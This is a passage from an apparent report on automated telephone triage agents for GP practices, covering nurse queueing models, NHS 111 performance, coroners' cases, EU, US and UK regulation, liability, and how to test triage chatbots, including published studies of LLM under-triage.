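The stricter trigger setting in the earlier example flags 117 calls in a ten-hour night, or 11.7 an hour. At ten minutes each, they would keep 1.95 nurses continuously busy. Two nurses would be busy 97.5% of the time, and because calls arrive in clusters, they could hardly ever catch up.

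Call centres estimate waits with the Erlang C model. It assumes that calls arrive at random at a steady average rate, that call lengths vary randomly around their average (following an exponential distribution), that nurses take calls in order and do nothing else, and that nobody hangs up. With *c* nurses, the mean wait in minutes is

*P* × 10 / (*c* − 1.95)

where *P* is the probability that a caller has to wait at all. It is 96% with two nurses, 42% with three and 16% with four.

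| Nurses | Mean wait | Callers waiting over 5 minutes | Calls sent to the ambulance service per night under a 5-minute rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 193 minutes | 94% | 32 |
| 3 | 4 minutes | 25% | 12 |
| 4 | Under 1 minute | 6% | 4 |

In the last column, callers no longer wait indefinitely. As in the protocol, any call still waiting after five minutes goes to the ambulance service, and this shortens the queue for everyone else. For simplicity, the example leaves out the doctor on call and the partner service.

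The average wait of 193 minutes applies to a queue that has run for weeks without a break, with about 38 people waiting at any time. A single night would not reach it. Two nurses can handle 12 calls an hour and only 11.7 arrive, so a queue that starts empty grows only through unlucky timing, and ten hours is too short for it to build up fully. By a rough calculation, the wait would average about half an hour over the night and reach about 50 minutes by the end, which is still far too long for a man with a tight chest.

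With three nurses, the mean wait is four minutes, but a quarter of callers would wait longer than the five-minute limit. A service should therefore base its staffing on the share of callers who wait too long rather than the mean wait.

The results also depend heavily on call length. Mohammed, Clements and colleagues (2012), in *Factors which influence the length of an out-of-hours telephone consultation in primary care*, found a mean of 7.78 minutes across 128,717 consultations at one service. At that length, the mean wait with two nurses drops from 193 minutes to about 11. But if one of the two nurses goes home ill, the other can take only six ten-minute calls an hour, and the queue grows by nearly six callers an hour.

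With two nurses, the five-minute rule would send about five real emergencies and 27 false alarms to the ambulance service each night. A practice that relies on this fallback every night is using ambulances to make up for having too few nurses.

### What happens to people who wait

Since April 2026, NHS 111 providers have had to answer calls within 20 seconds on average, keep abandoned calls to 3% or less, and have clinicians assess at least 90% of callback patients on time, according to NHS England's *Integrated urgent care key performance indicators 2025/26*. That June, the average wait was 81 seconds and 4.6% of calls were abandoned, both well outside the limits. In December 2025, which had a holiday peak of 61,000 calls a day, the figures were 84 seconds and 4.8%, according to NHS England (2026). These are monthly averages for all hours, so waits at particular times of the night may be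 much longer.

Callbacks are often late. *An analysis of NHS 111 demand for primary care services* (Pilbery, Smith and colleagues, 2024) followed 56,102 calls from the Bradford area in 2021 that ended with advice to contact primary care. Among callers who were due a contact within an hour and whose next contact was with primary care, only 37% had it on time. Across all time limits, the on-time share was 56% for calls made out of hours and 64% for those made in working hours. A quarter of all callers due a contact within an hour had no recorded healthcare contact in the next three days.

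Those callers weren't triaged as needing an ambulance, and some of them probably got better. The study shows how often the arrangement fails, but it didn't measure deaths or other harm from the delays.

Coroners' reports include examples of the harm. Thomas Mallinson, 79, had diabetes and kidney disease and had been vomiting for days when his wife dialled 999 just before midnight in November 2024. The ambulance service passed the case to the out-of-hours provider, and she was told to expect a doctor's call within two hours. She waited until 4 am, but nobody rang. He reached hospital the next day and died two days later.

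The coroner's *Regulation 28 Report to Prevent Future Deaths* (Shaw, 2025) states that the night clinicians could not work through the queue while also visiting patients, and that nothing alerted the ambulance service that the case was still open. Shaw found that Mallinson would most likely have survived with timely admission. The missed callback was one of several failures over four days, so the death can't be blamed on it alone.

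A daytime case shows how a handoff can fail after someone has requested an ambulance. In January 2025, a 111 clinician requested one for Jake Hartwright, who had severe vomiting and had passed out. The ambulance service cancelled it and sent the case to a telephone service, which gave him advice and closed the case. He had a cardiac arrest that afternoon and died the next morning. In *Jake Hartwright*, coroner Didcock (2026) could not say that the failures contributed more than minimally to his death, but she criticised the practice of not telling waiting families that no ambulance was coming.

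### An unanswered queue and the way out of it

Mandatory escalation protects callers only if someone answers the transferred call. In March 2020, when Covid-19 overwhelmed NHS 111, only about half of calls were answered, according to Patient Safety Learning's *NHS 111's response to callers with Covid-19 related symptoms during the pandemic* (2022). At that answer rate, a detector that caught and transferred 95% of emergencies would connect fewer than half of all emergencies to a person.

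Telling a caller "I'm putting you through to a nurse" can do harm if nobody answers, because it gives the caller a reason to stay on the line instead of dialling 999, just as Mallinson's wife had a reason to wait up. The agent should never say that help is arranged until someone has accepted the call.

Phone services can let callers skip the queue. *Giving callers the option to bypass the telephone waiting line in out-of-hours services* (Ebert, Huibers and colleagues, 2019) describes two Danish services that told callers to press 9 if they couldn't wait. Only 3% did so. In Copenhagen, the median wait was 45 seconds for those callers and 177 seconds for the rest. The option is easy to provide, but the man with the tight chest probably wouldn't use it, and the study didn't establish how many seriously ill callers stayed in the queue.

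The system should connect the caller straight to the ambulance service in any of these situations:

- The trigger itself calls for an ambulance.
- A nurse-level red flag has come up, and the expected wait for every available clinician is longer than the trigger's limit.
- Nobody on the contact list has accepted the call within that limit.
- A fault prevents the system from transferring a flagged caller to a clinician.

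The crisis-line exception for suicidal callers still applies on nights and weekends. When the system can already predict a delay, there is no reason to make a caller wait five minutes to confirm it. This matters most on nights when delays are long.

An ambulance service is much more likely to answer promptly. English 999 calls took seven seconds to answer on average in June 2026, a busy month, according to the Association of Ambulance Chief Executives' *National Ambulance Data* (2026). Crews take longer to arrive. According to NHS Providers, the average response to the most urgent category was just over eight minutes in January 2026, and the target for category 2, which covers most suspected heart attacks, is 18 minutes, temporarily relaxed to 30. Callers may still wait a long time, but a dispatcher has their address and can raise the priority if they get worse.

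### Whether to start at night

The case for automation is strongest where the alternative is voicemail. If a man with a tight chest rings on a Sunday and ignores the recorded advice to dial 999, he may leave a message that nobody hears until Monday. An agent that only recognised chest tightness and connected him to a nurse or an ambulance would be a large improvement.

The case against using automated triage at night is that fewer people are around to catch a mistake. No receptionist overhears a strange conversation, no GP knows that this patient never complains, and hours may pass before anyone reads the transcript. Nurses and doctors also seem to make more errors at night, so the clinician who takes the transfer is less likely to catch a mistake than they would be during the day.

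A voicemail recording can help more callers than an automated agent if the agent often fails to connect them to a person. Of 100 callers with an emergency, suppose 30 dial 999 after hearing the recording. An agent that recognises 80 of the 100 emergencies and connects 90% of those callers to a person helps 72. If staff answer the on-call phone only a third of the time and there is no fallback, the agent helps about 27. These numbers are invented, and they assume that callers don't give up on the agent and dial 999 themselves.

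A practice with only voicemail therefore has good reason to use an agent at night, provided that the ambulance connection and the on-call rota work. It could first run the agent during the day, when staff can listen in and take over. A practice whose nurses already answer promptly has much less to gain and should keep them answering calls first, at least until the agent has done well during the day.

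## What law and professional standards require

The main laws and safety standards covering this software in the European Union, the United States and the United Kingdom require companies and health services to find risks, reduce them and keep records. None of them lists red flags or sets a time limit for an automated system to hand a flagged caller to a clinician, so the people who write the trigger list decide what goes on it and set its five-minute limit.

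California requires health insurance plans to offer telephone triage at all hours, with a wait of no more than 30 minutes. This limit, like the Dutch inspectorate's 30-second standard and the NHS 111 targets, applies to people answering phones. A service could meet California's limit even if a man with a tight chest waited 30 minutes, six times as long as the draft trigger allows.

The Dutch board revises its red-flag criteria far more often than a parliament could, which is a good reason to keep such criteria out of statutes. But without a statutory list, two practices can lawfully use very different lists, and their patients have no way of knowing.

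### When triage software is a medical device in the EU

In the EU, software is a medical device if its manufacturer intends it for a medical purpose, such as diagnosing or monitoring disease in individual patients. According to the Medical Device Coordination Group's *Guidance on Qualification and Classification of Software* (2019), revised in June 2025, the risk of harm does not affect whether software qualifies as a medical device. The guidance represents the shared view of the member states' regulators but isn't legally binding.

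Systems for booking appointments and billing are not devices in themselves, but a module added to one can be. Under the guidance, a laboratory module that judges how critical each test is and reorders the queue counts as a device. A module that moves callers up a queue because of their symptoms does much the same thing. A supplier also can't safely describe its red-flag detector as a simple keyword search, because the exception for simple searches doesn't cover language processing with a medical purpose. The law firm DORDA considers any chatbot that performs triage a device (*Regulatory Boundaries in the Age of Health AI*).

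Devices fall into four classes, from I (lowest risk) through IIa and IIb to III. Software that informs decisions about diagnosis or treatment is in class IIa, unless a wrong decision could cause serious deterioration (IIb) or death or irreversible harm (III). A missed heart attack can kill, which points to class III. However, an illustrative table in the guidance puts software that "drives clinical management" of a critical condition in IIb, and the international framework behind the table includes triage under that heading. The manufacturer can therefore argue for IIb, but hardly for class I, where manufacturers certify most devices themselves. An outside body must assess devices in class IIa and above.

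### Emergency calls and the AI Act

The EU's AI Act imposes extra duties on "high-risk" systems, including risk management, record-keeping and human oversight. A triage agent is high-risk if it is a medical device that needs an outside assessment. It can also be high-risk under point 5(d) of the Act's Annex III, which covers AI that classifies emergency calls or sets priorities for ambulances, as well as "emergency healthcare patient triage systems".

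The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) suggests interpreting "emergency calls" through EU telecoms law, which covers calls to answering points reached through numbers such as 112. On that reading, a call to a GP's booking line isn't an emergency call, even if the caller is having a heart attack, but the booking agent could still count as an emergency triage system.

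An AI system can still be high-risk when a person stays in charge. The Commission's examples of high-risk AI include software that listens for signs of a life-threatening emergency while a human call-taker handles the call. They also include chatbots that trigger emergency medical services within medical institutions, even without a clinical assessment. Software that only transcribes emergency calls and picks out keywords is outside point 5(d). So is appointment scheduling, partly because it "does not relate to life-threatening emergencies". That is true of most booking calls, but some callers describe emergency symptoms while booking an appointment.

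These guidelines are a draft. Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act High Risk Classification 2026* reports that the consultation closed on 23 July and that the Commission expects to adopt a final version by the end of the year. Only the EU's Court of Justice can give a binding interpretation.

An amendment adopted in July 2026 postponed the high-risk duties, as the text on EUR-Lex shows:

| | Original date | Current date |
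|---|---|---|
| Uses listed in Annex III, such as emergency triage that isn't a medical device | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| Products covered by Annex I, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

Systems already on the market by the current date are exempt unless their design later changes significantly. Those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. A supplier that replaces its language model every few months may soon lose the exemption, though it is not yet settled whether a new model counts as a significant change.

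The Slovenian regulator AKOS says in *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence* that the amendment didn't postpone the duty to tell people they are talking to an AI. A voice agent should therefore already say in its greeting that it is an AI.

### Human oversight when nobody is listening

Article 14 of the AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. These people must be able to understand the system's limits, override its output and stop it. They must also be aware of automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output too readily. The organisation using the system has to choose people with the necessary training and authority to oversee it.

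This is difficult on an automated phone line. A nurse who reads transcripts days later can't step into the call, and one nurse can't listen to ten calls at once. The Act doesn't prescribe an arrangement for phone agents, but one plausible way to comply is to have a named clinician on each shift who is alerted to every red flag and every caller the system can't understand, and who can take over the call. The clinician can also divert all calls to people if the agent malfunctions. When a call is transferred, the screen shows the caller's own words, because a label such as "no other red flags" could lead the clinician to skip questions.

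The clinician's power to override the agent is compatible with a binding rule, which restricts only the software.

### The FDA and software that advises patients

In the United States, a 2016 law exempts decision-support software from regulation as a medical device if it meets four conditions. The software must work with medical information, but must not analyse medical images or signals. It must also support a health professional's decision and let that professional independently review the basis for each recommendation. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) replaced its 2022 guidance on these conditions on 6 January 2026, according to Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026).

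An agent that advises callers directly doesn't meet the third condition. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* confirms that the agency's existing digital health policies still apply to device software intended for patients or caregivers. The new guidance is more lenient towards some software that gives a single recommendation, but National Law Review's *Ringing in the New Year with Digital Health* (2026) describes the change as applying to software that advises health care providers. JD Supra's *(Don’t Fear) the Regulator* notes that even software for clinicians remains regulated if it supports time-critical decisions. A tool that helps a nurse decide whether to send an ambulance could still be a device.

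The FDA may not review a product even if it falls outside the exemption. Under a separate, older policy, the agency doesn't intend to enforce device requirements for certain low-risk software. Its examples include symptom questionnaires that recommend the most suitable type of health care facility, which is close to triage. A supplier could rely on that example, but it is much less clear that the policy covers a voice agent that handles suspected heart attacks and determines whether they reach a nurse.

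### State laws and nursing licences

States add rules on what an agent may call itself and what it must tell patients. In California, health providers that use generative AI for clinical messages must say so and explain how to reach a person. On a phone call, they must give this notice at the start and the end. The law exempts messages that a licensed provider has reviewed, and it doesn't cover administrative matters such as scheduling. A call about an appointment that turns to chest tightness may come under the law partway through, so giving the notice on every call is simplest.

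California also prohibits AI products from implying that a licensed professional is giving the advice. Oregon bars non-human entities from using nursing titles, so a company couldn't sell an agent there as "Nurse Anna".

California and New York passed laws in 2025 that require operators of AI companions to have a protocol for users who express suicidal thoughts, including referral to a crisis service. Both exclude software used only for customer service, so a booking agent would probably fall outside them. The referral they require is also weaker than the warm transfer in the draft trigger.

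Nurses generally need a licence in the state where the patient is during the call. Most states have joined an agreement that lets nurses work in any member state on one licence, but a practice's backup nurse line may still be unable to take some callers. The agent therefore has a legal as well as a practical reason to ask where the caller is.

Licensing rules also limit what nurses can hand over. US guidelines allow nurses to delegate tasks but not nursing judgement. A Californian law on telephone advice by health plans allows unlicensed staff to ask questions on a licensed colleague's behalf, but not to use the answers to decide when someone needs to be seen. The law concerns staff rather than software. If a court applied the same principle to a voice agent, the agent could collect symptoms for a nurse but not decide the disposition.

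### Device rules and NHS safety standards in the UK

How Great Britain regulates a device also depends on its intended purpose. Its regulations derive from older EU rules that put much software in class I, although the regulator has proposed moving more of it into higher classes. Northern Ireland follows the current EU rules, so the same triage software may need an outside assessment there but not in Great Britain.

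In England, two NHS clinical safety standards apply to health IT whether or not it is a medical device. DCB0129 applies to the manufacturer and DCB0160 to the organisation that puts the system into use. Both organisations must appoint a clinical safety officer, a registered clinician trained in clinical risk management, who approves the safety documents. These include a hazard log, which records how the system could harm patients, how likely and severe that harm would be, and what the organisation has done about it.

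A practice could record the central hazard in this way:

| Part of the entry | Draft text |
|---|---|
| Hazard | Agent books an appointment for a caller who has reported chest tightness |
| Possible causes | Speech recognition error; wording missing from the trigger list; detector not running |
| Possible harm | Death from an untreated heart attack |
| Manufacturer's controls | Two independent detectors; no booking while a red flag is open |
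| Practice's controls | Nurse on duty; tested ambulance connection; calls diverted to staff if the detector fails |
| Evidence | Results of scripted test calls, including the failures |
| Remaining risk | Severity and likelihood after controls, with the safety officer's reasons for accepting it |

The two standards separate the manufacturer's responsibilities from the practice's, a division that a sales contract can blur. The manufacturer can't know whether anyone answers the practice's on-call phone at 3 am, and the practice can't inspect the detector's code. But the standards don't set a minimum sensitivity, so a safety officer could accept a detector that misses one emergency in ten if the documents gave reasons. A complete hazard log therefore doesn't prove that the agent is safe.

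### Standards for telephone nurses

Professional standards for telephone nursing leave the decision to the nurse. In the United States, the American Academy of Ambulatory Care Nursing treats decision-support tools as aids to a registered nurse's assessment, not substitutes for it. In the UK, the Nursing and Midwifery Council's code makes nurses accountable for what they delegate and requires them to act on concerns about patient safety. A nurse who noticed that flagged calls kept arriving late would have a duty to report it, regardless of what the supplier's contract promised.

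Accreditation is usually voluntary, and accreditors mostly assess the organisation. URAC, an American accreditor, examines how health call centres train staff, approve clinical content and monitor waiting times. An accredited nurse line is a better destination for a transferred call than an unknown one, but its accreditation doesn't cover the software that selects calls for transfer.

### A "scheduling only" agent hears about chest pain

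If the 61-year-old man's practice uses an agent sold as "scheduling only", the agent's legal status depends on what the supplier intends it to do after the man mentions his chest. The table shows the likely status of three designs, although regulators could disagree about the middle one.

| | Ignores symptoms and books | Transfers anyone who reports a listed symptom | Asks about symptoms and decides the urgency |
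|---|---|---|---|
| EU device rules | Not a device | Arguable | Device |
| EU AI Act, once the duties apply | Not high-risk | Arguable | High-risk |
| FDA | Exempt as scheduling software | Unclear | Probably a device, though the FDA may not enforce the rules |
| NHS clinical safety standards | Apply | Apply | Apply |

Device law imposes the fewest obligations on the most dangerous design, so a supplier might even remove a red-flag detector to keep its product out of regulation. Defining medical devices by intended purpose has some justification, because otherwise every calendar and telephone in a surgery could become one. But the result is perverse for an agent that answers patients' calls. The NHS standards handle this case better because they start from the hazard.

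Under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), excluding high-risk uses in the terms of service isn't enough if the supplier's examples or marketing promote them. If the supplier's website promises to "spot urgent patients and get them seen first", a "scheduling only" clause in the contract probably won't keep the system from being classified as high-risk.

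The practice can also change the product's status by changing its intended purpose. It does this if it instructs an agent meant only for booking to ask callers how bad their pain is and choose between an appointment today and one next week. The practice may then take on a provider's legal duties under the AI Act, which few surgeries could fulfil.

### Who answers for a miss

If the agent books the man for Friday and he dies that night, the practice is the most obvious party to sue, because it owes its patients a duty of care and chose to let the agent answer their calls. An English case about a human receptionist is a useful guide. In 2010, Michael Darnley went to a hospital emergency department with a head injury, and the receptionist told him he would wait up to four or five hours, when a triage nurse would have seen him within 30 minutes. He left after 19 minutes and later suffered permanent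 brain damage. In 2018, the UK Supreme Court held the hospital trust liable for the misleading information, and it made no difference that a receptionist rather than a clinician had given it.

A practice would therefore struggle to defend itself by saying its agent was only a receptionist. But the cases differ, because the hospital gave false information about waiting times, whereas the booking agent would have failed to react to a symptom. The man's family would also have to prove that a prompt handoff would probably have saved him.

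The supplier may be liable too, especially if it knew that the detector missed common wording. In the EU, a new directive makes manufacturers liable for defective software, including AI, put on the market after 9 December 2026, without proof of negligence. In the United States, liability varies by state, and courts have disagreed about whether software counts as a product. The contract between supplier and practice can determine which of them ultimately pays, but it can't remove the practice's duty to the patient.

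A nurse would bear little responsibility for a call she never received, but if she received it and lowered its urgency without speaking to the caller, she could face both a negligence claim and action by her professional regulator. The clinical safety officer would have to justify approving the system, but isn't automatically liable for every missed red flag. The hazard log would be important evidence, particularly if it listed missed chest pain as a risk but no controls for it.

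## Testing the system before it takes calls

A practice that has approved its trigger list and checked its ambulance connection still doesn't know whether the agent will detect a caller's report of a tight chest. It can find out in stages, starting with tests that put nobody at risk.

| Test | What it can show | What it leaves unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Written vignettes (patient cases with an agreed correct disposition) | Whether the system recognises an emergency when it has all the facts | Whether it would get those facts from a caller |
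| Simulated conversations, with software playing the patient | Whether it asks the right questions and holds firm over many turns | How real people talk |
| Actors ringing the real line | Whether speech recognition, timing and transfer work together | How often emergencies come up, and wording that no scriptwriter thought of |
| Replayed recordings of past calls | Whether it copes with real voices, words and background noise | How callers would have answered the agent's own questions |
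| Silent running beside nurses on live calls | How many emergencies and false alarms it flags in the real mix of calls | How callers behave with a machine, and whether the handoff works |
| Supervised trial, with a clinician listening in | How the whole service works with patients | Rare failures, unless the trial is very large |

Vignettes are the cheapest of these tests, and the best-known recent results come from them.

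### ChatGPT Health on 60 written cases

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a consumer tool for health questions, on 7 January 2026. Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues began testing it two days later and reported the results in *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (2026). They wrote two versions of each of 30 scenarios, one with only symptoms and history and one that added vital signs, examination findings and laboratory results. They ran each of the 60 versions 16 times, varying the patient's race and sex, whether the patient mentioned an obstacle to getting care, and whether family or friends had downplayed the symptoms. Each time, ChatGPT Health had to pick one of four letters, from A (monitor at home) to D (go to the emergency department now), without asking any questions.

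The team's headline finding is that ChatGPT Health under-triaged 52% of emergencies. The paper's supplement shows how few scenarios this figure rests on.

| Emergency | Under-triaged, with test results | Under-triaged, symptoms only | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asthma attack | 13 of 16 | 15 of 16 | 28 of 32 |
| Early diabetic ketoacidosis (a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood) | 5 of 16 | 0 of 16 | 5 of 32 |
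| Stroke, anaphylaxis, meningitis and aortic dissection | 0 of 64 | 0 of 64 | 0 of 128 |

The 52% is 33 of the 64 responses in the first two rows. The team added the four classic emergencies after a reviewer questioned the small number of emergency cases. Including them would lower the rate to 17%. Neither percentage estimates how often ChatGPT Health misses emergencies in general, because both depend on which scenarios the team chose.

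The asthma patient had been wheezing for 12 hours and had used a rescue inhaler four times with only partial relief. ChatGPT Health noted that the patient's carbon dioxide was slightly high, an early sign of failing breathing, but treated the ability to speak in full sentences as reassuring. The asthma trigger drafted earlier would probably have fired, because four uses in 12 hours suggest each use helped for less than four hours.

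A relative's remark playing down the symptoms affected ChatGPT Health's answers only in borderline cases, where the physicians accepted either of two neighbouring levels. With such a remark, 32 of 240 answers (13.3%) differed from the baseline, compared with 8 of 240 (3.3%) without one. Of these 40 changed answers, 21 were less urgent than the baseline, and nearly all the answers that changed after a remark were still acceptable. In clear-cut urgent and emergency cases, under-triage was no more common with the remark than without it, so these results do not show that such remarks cause missed emergencies.

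The team also recorded whether a banner offering the 988 crisis line appeared. In one scenario, a 27-year-old said he had thought about taking a lot of pills. The banner appeared in 16 of 16 runs without laboratory data and in 0 of 16 with normal results added. The pattern reversed in another suicide scenario, where the banner appeared in 16 of 16 runs with the data and 7 of 16 without them. Ten of the 14 suicide scenarios never produced the banner.

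The evidence is weak for Ramaswamy and colleagues' claim that the banner was inverted, appearing more often for patients who had no method in mind than for those who did. By the supplement's grouping, it appeared in 23 of 96 responses about active suicidal thoughts without a method and 16 of 96 about such thoughts with a method, and in each group all the banners came from one scenario. The difference within the pills scenario is more worrying, since normal blood tests don't make someone less suicidal. Someone testing a phone agent should therefore surround each red flag with irrelevant details, such as an upcoming appointment or parking.

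### The same cases with other answer formats

In March 2026, a research group in Sydney argued that the test format, rather than the models' ability, had caused the failures. Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues have since added a larger experiment and narrowed that claim in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026).

Their original experiment used 17 new scenarios and five models. For an asthma case, GPT-5.2 recommended emergency care in 4 of 25 runs when it had to answer with a letter and in all 25 when it could answer in its own words. Allowing free-text answers raised the count from 6 to 25 for Gemini 3 Flash and from 0 to 25 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Two Claude models recommended emergency care every time in both formats.

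In the larger experiment, the group gave Ramaswamy's 60 vignettes to six models. The table covers the four vignettes that the 52% figure is based on, two versions each of the asthma and ketoacidosis scenarios.

| Wording of the case | Answer | Emergencies under-triaged |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Letter | 17% |
| Original | Own words | 35% |
| Rewritten as a patient might put it | Letter | 21% |
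| Rewritten as a patient might put it | Own words | 50% |

This time, letting the models answer freely made them look worse. Two language models graded the free answers. Every patient-style answer they marked as under-triage had received a C, which means seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours. But many of these answers told the patient to be seen the same day, and to go to the emergency department if, for instance, a ketone test was high. Across all 60 rewritten vignettes, 60% of the free answers made escalation depend on something the patient still had to check or report.

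Fraile Navarro and colleagues conclude that the under-triage rate depends heavily on the format. They acknowledge that they can't fully separate a change in the advice from a change in its scoring, because the models produced new answers for each format. The replication is also limited because it didn't include ChatGPT Health, which wasn't available in their region, and because the table rests on the same two scenarios as the original headline result.

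Pulse's *ChatGPT failed to spot over 50% of medical emergencies, study finds* reports that OpenAI welcomed independent research but said that the study didn't reflect how people typically use ChatGPT Health, and that the company continuously updates the model. The objection about typical use is fair, since few patients ask for a single-letter answer. But Pulse reports no results from OpenAI on more realistic use, and continuous updates are a reason to repeat a safety test rather than disregard it.

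The 52% is not a reliable general miss rate, but some of the underlying problems remain. When the asthma vignette contained only symptoms, the six models sent the patient to the emergency department in at most a third of runs, whatever the format. A physician who audited the answers did not think the emergency department was the only defensible choice, so the low rate may partly reflect disagreement about the correct answer. The format also doesn't explain the missing crisis banner, because ChatGPT Health had to answer with a letter whether or not the laboratory data were included.

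The replication also provides stronger evidence that remarks playing down symptoms can change a model's advice. On the original symptoms-only ketoacidosis prompt, Claude Opus 4.6 recommended emergency care in 8 of 8 runs without such a remark and 1 of 8 with one. GPT-5.2 recommended it every time. A practice therefore can't assume that if one model is unaffected by such remarks, another will be too.

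For a phone agent, the best way to address the dispute over format is to test the finished product and score what it does with the call. "Go to hospital if your ketones are high" is safe advice only if the patient can measure them and acts on the result. An agent can ask about ketones during the call, and the tester can record whether it then transferred the patient.

### Psychiatric emergencies in 15 chatbots

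*Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (Weilnhammer, Luettgau and colleagues, 2026) tested the chatbots on 112 vignettes covering suicidal thoughts, psychosis, eating disorders, drug withdrawal and other problems. Each chatbot received one long message per vignette and chose among four levels of urgency. The chatbots under-triaged 23 of 415 emergency messages (5.5%), each time recommending an assessment within 24 to 48 hours. All 763 other errors were over-triage, and the chatbots that missed the fewest emergencies tended to over-triage the most.

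The chatbots also rated their confidence, and the rating was high for all 23 missed emergencies. A rule that transfers the caller when the chatbot reports low confidence would therefore have caught none of them. Because 95.6% of all the ratings were high, these 23 don't show that the chatbots were especially sure of the answers they got wrong.

In the missed cases, the chatbots often identified that the patient was getting much worse or could no longer stay safe, but gave a lower urgency rating on the grounds that the patient wasn't actively suicidal or violent. A trigger list that covers only suicide and violence would have the same gap, so it also needs to include findings such as sudden confusion or a person with psychosis who has stopped eating and drinking.

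The answer format mattered less in this study. The chatbots recognised 94.4% of emergencies with the four categories and 96.2% when the team removed them and asked for a one-sentence recommendation. Two of the researchers are Microsoft employees and a third is a contractor for the company. Microsoft develops its own health assistant and paid for the clinicians' ratings of the vignettes. The study didn't include any Microsoft chatbot.

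Newer models still miss some emergencies in written questions. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* reports that, among 50 high-risk responses from each model to questions about breathing problems, ChatGPT-5.5 under-triaged four, Gemini 3.5 Flash eight and Grok 4.1 eleven. Even if the 50 responses were independent, four misses would be compatible with a true miss rate between about 2% and 19%.

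### What a complete message leaves out

The messages in the psychiatric test had a median length of 564 words and contained every fact needed for the decision. Few callers provide such complete information. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) measured how much this matters by giving 1,298 people in the UK medical scenarios and randomly assigning them to use one of three language models or whatever they would normally use at home.

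On their own, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and the right disposition in 56.3%. People using the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and the right disposition in fewer than 44.2%, which was no better than the control group. The participants were acting out scenarios rather than seeking help for themselves, and the models are now old. Still, the study shows that a model can do well when given a complete description of a case, yet fail to help someone who has to describe the problem themselves.

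Simulated conversations test some of that exchange. *SIM-UT* (2026) describes software that plays patients to test triage chatbots, including agents on WhatsApp in Kenya and South Africa. In one conversation, the simulated patient played down the symptoms in six different ways without adding clinical information. After the developers revised the agent's instructions, it kept to its decision to escalate every time. Each round of 19 to 37 scenarios took a few hours, so a team can repeat the tests after every change.

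In the early Kenyan rounds, the simulation software carried memories over from one scenario to the next, and a routing fault left one run with no escalation actions. Fraile Navarro's group also found an error in its scoring software that had made some models appear to over-triage more than they did. Every batch of tests should therefore include a few calls with a known result, such as one in which the caller plainly reports crushing chest pain. If that call doesn't produce a transfer, the team should check the test equipment as well as the agent.

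Simulated patients can also be too cooperative. Bean's team found that conversations with simulated patients did not predict the failures they saw with real people. *TriageSim* (2026) makes simulations somewhat more realistic by adding adjustable hesitations to patients' speech and producing synthetic audio along with the transcripts. The audio can test speech recognition under controlled conditions, but it can't replace tests with real callers, who may be frightened and on a bad mobile connection.

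None of the text tests shows whether a phone agent would mishear "breathe" as "come" or interrupt a breathless caller. The vignettes also open with a health problem, whereas the man with the tight chest opens with his appointment. Nor do the tests show whether a nurse's phone rings when the system gives the correct letter.

### Actors, recordings and live calls

Actors can test the whole chain by posing as callers, as Mellor's team did with human receptionists. The scripts should leave out the diagnosis, since receptionists did much better when the caller said "stroke". Some calls should begin with a request for an appointment, some should come from a relative, and some should be made at 3 am. In others, the actor should hang up halfway, fall silent or refuse the transfer. A practice must never place test calls to a live ambulance line until the ambulance service has agreed to a time, and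 should use a test number until then.

Recordings of past calls contain wording that scriptwriters would not invent. The tester should choose recordings by what later happened to the patient, using hospital and death records. If the tester picks only calls that nurses marked as urgent, the set will leave out every emergency the nurses missed, and the agent will seem to match the nurses perfectly. Replaying a call tests speech recognition and the detector, but the recorded caller is answering a nurse's questions, which may have drawn out symptoms the agent would not have asked about.

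In silent running, the detector monitors live calls while nurses handle them as usual, without seeing its flags. This shows how many false alarms the real mix of calls would produce. It also raises an ethical problem when the detector flags a caller whom the nurse has just told to stay at home. The practice should have another clinician check every such disagreement within minutes, even though ringing the patient back may change the outcome the test was meant to measure.

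In the final stage of testing, patients talk to the agent under supervision. In *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (2026), 100 patients at a primary care clinic talked to AMIE, a chatbot that takes a history and suggests possible diagnoses. A physician watched every conversation live and could stop it under criteria set in advance. This is a good model for a first trial on a phone line, but none of the patients needed emergency care, so the study did not test how AMIE handles real emergencies. On a line where 2% of callers have an emergency, a trial of 100 calls would include two emergencies on average, and about one such trial in eight would include none.

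### How many emergencies a test needs

Suppose an agent catches all 300 emergencies in a test. If its true miss rate were 1%, the chance of this happening would be 0.99^300, or about 5%. A higher miss rate would make it even less likely, so the tester can be reasonably confident that the true rate is no higher than about 1%. When a test has no misses, this upper limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of emergencies.

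If 2% of callers have an emergency, it takes about 15,000 calls to find 300 emergencies. A practice that takes 100 calls a day would need five months to receive that many. If the system misses even one emergency, the test requires considerably more calls.

| Emergencies missed | Emergencies needed to show a miss rate of 1% or less | Calls needed at 2% prevalence |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 300 | 15,000 |
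| 1 | 473 | about 24,000 |
| 2 | 628 | about 31,000 |

The team has to set the number of test calls in advance. If it keeps adding calls after each miss until the result looks good enough, the 5% no longer holds.

It takes even more emergencies to show that an agent is safer than a nurse. Suppose nurses miss 5% of emergencies and the agent misses 3%. For an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level, the number of emergencies needed in each group is

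(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.05 × 0.95 + 0.03 × 0.97) / (0.05 − 0.03)²

which comes to about 1,500. At 2% prevalence, that is 75,000 calls per group. Silent running can reduce this, because the nurse and the detector hear the same calls. If both miss the same 2% of emergencies, about 780 emergencies are enough, or 39,000 calls. A single practice can't collect that many in a reasonable time, so suppliers and groups of practices would have to pool their results.

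A tester can collect emergencies more quickly from recordings, picking out 300 without replaying the other 14,700 calls. But the share of correct flags in such a set would look far too high, so the tester also needs a random sample of ordinary calls to estimate false alarms.

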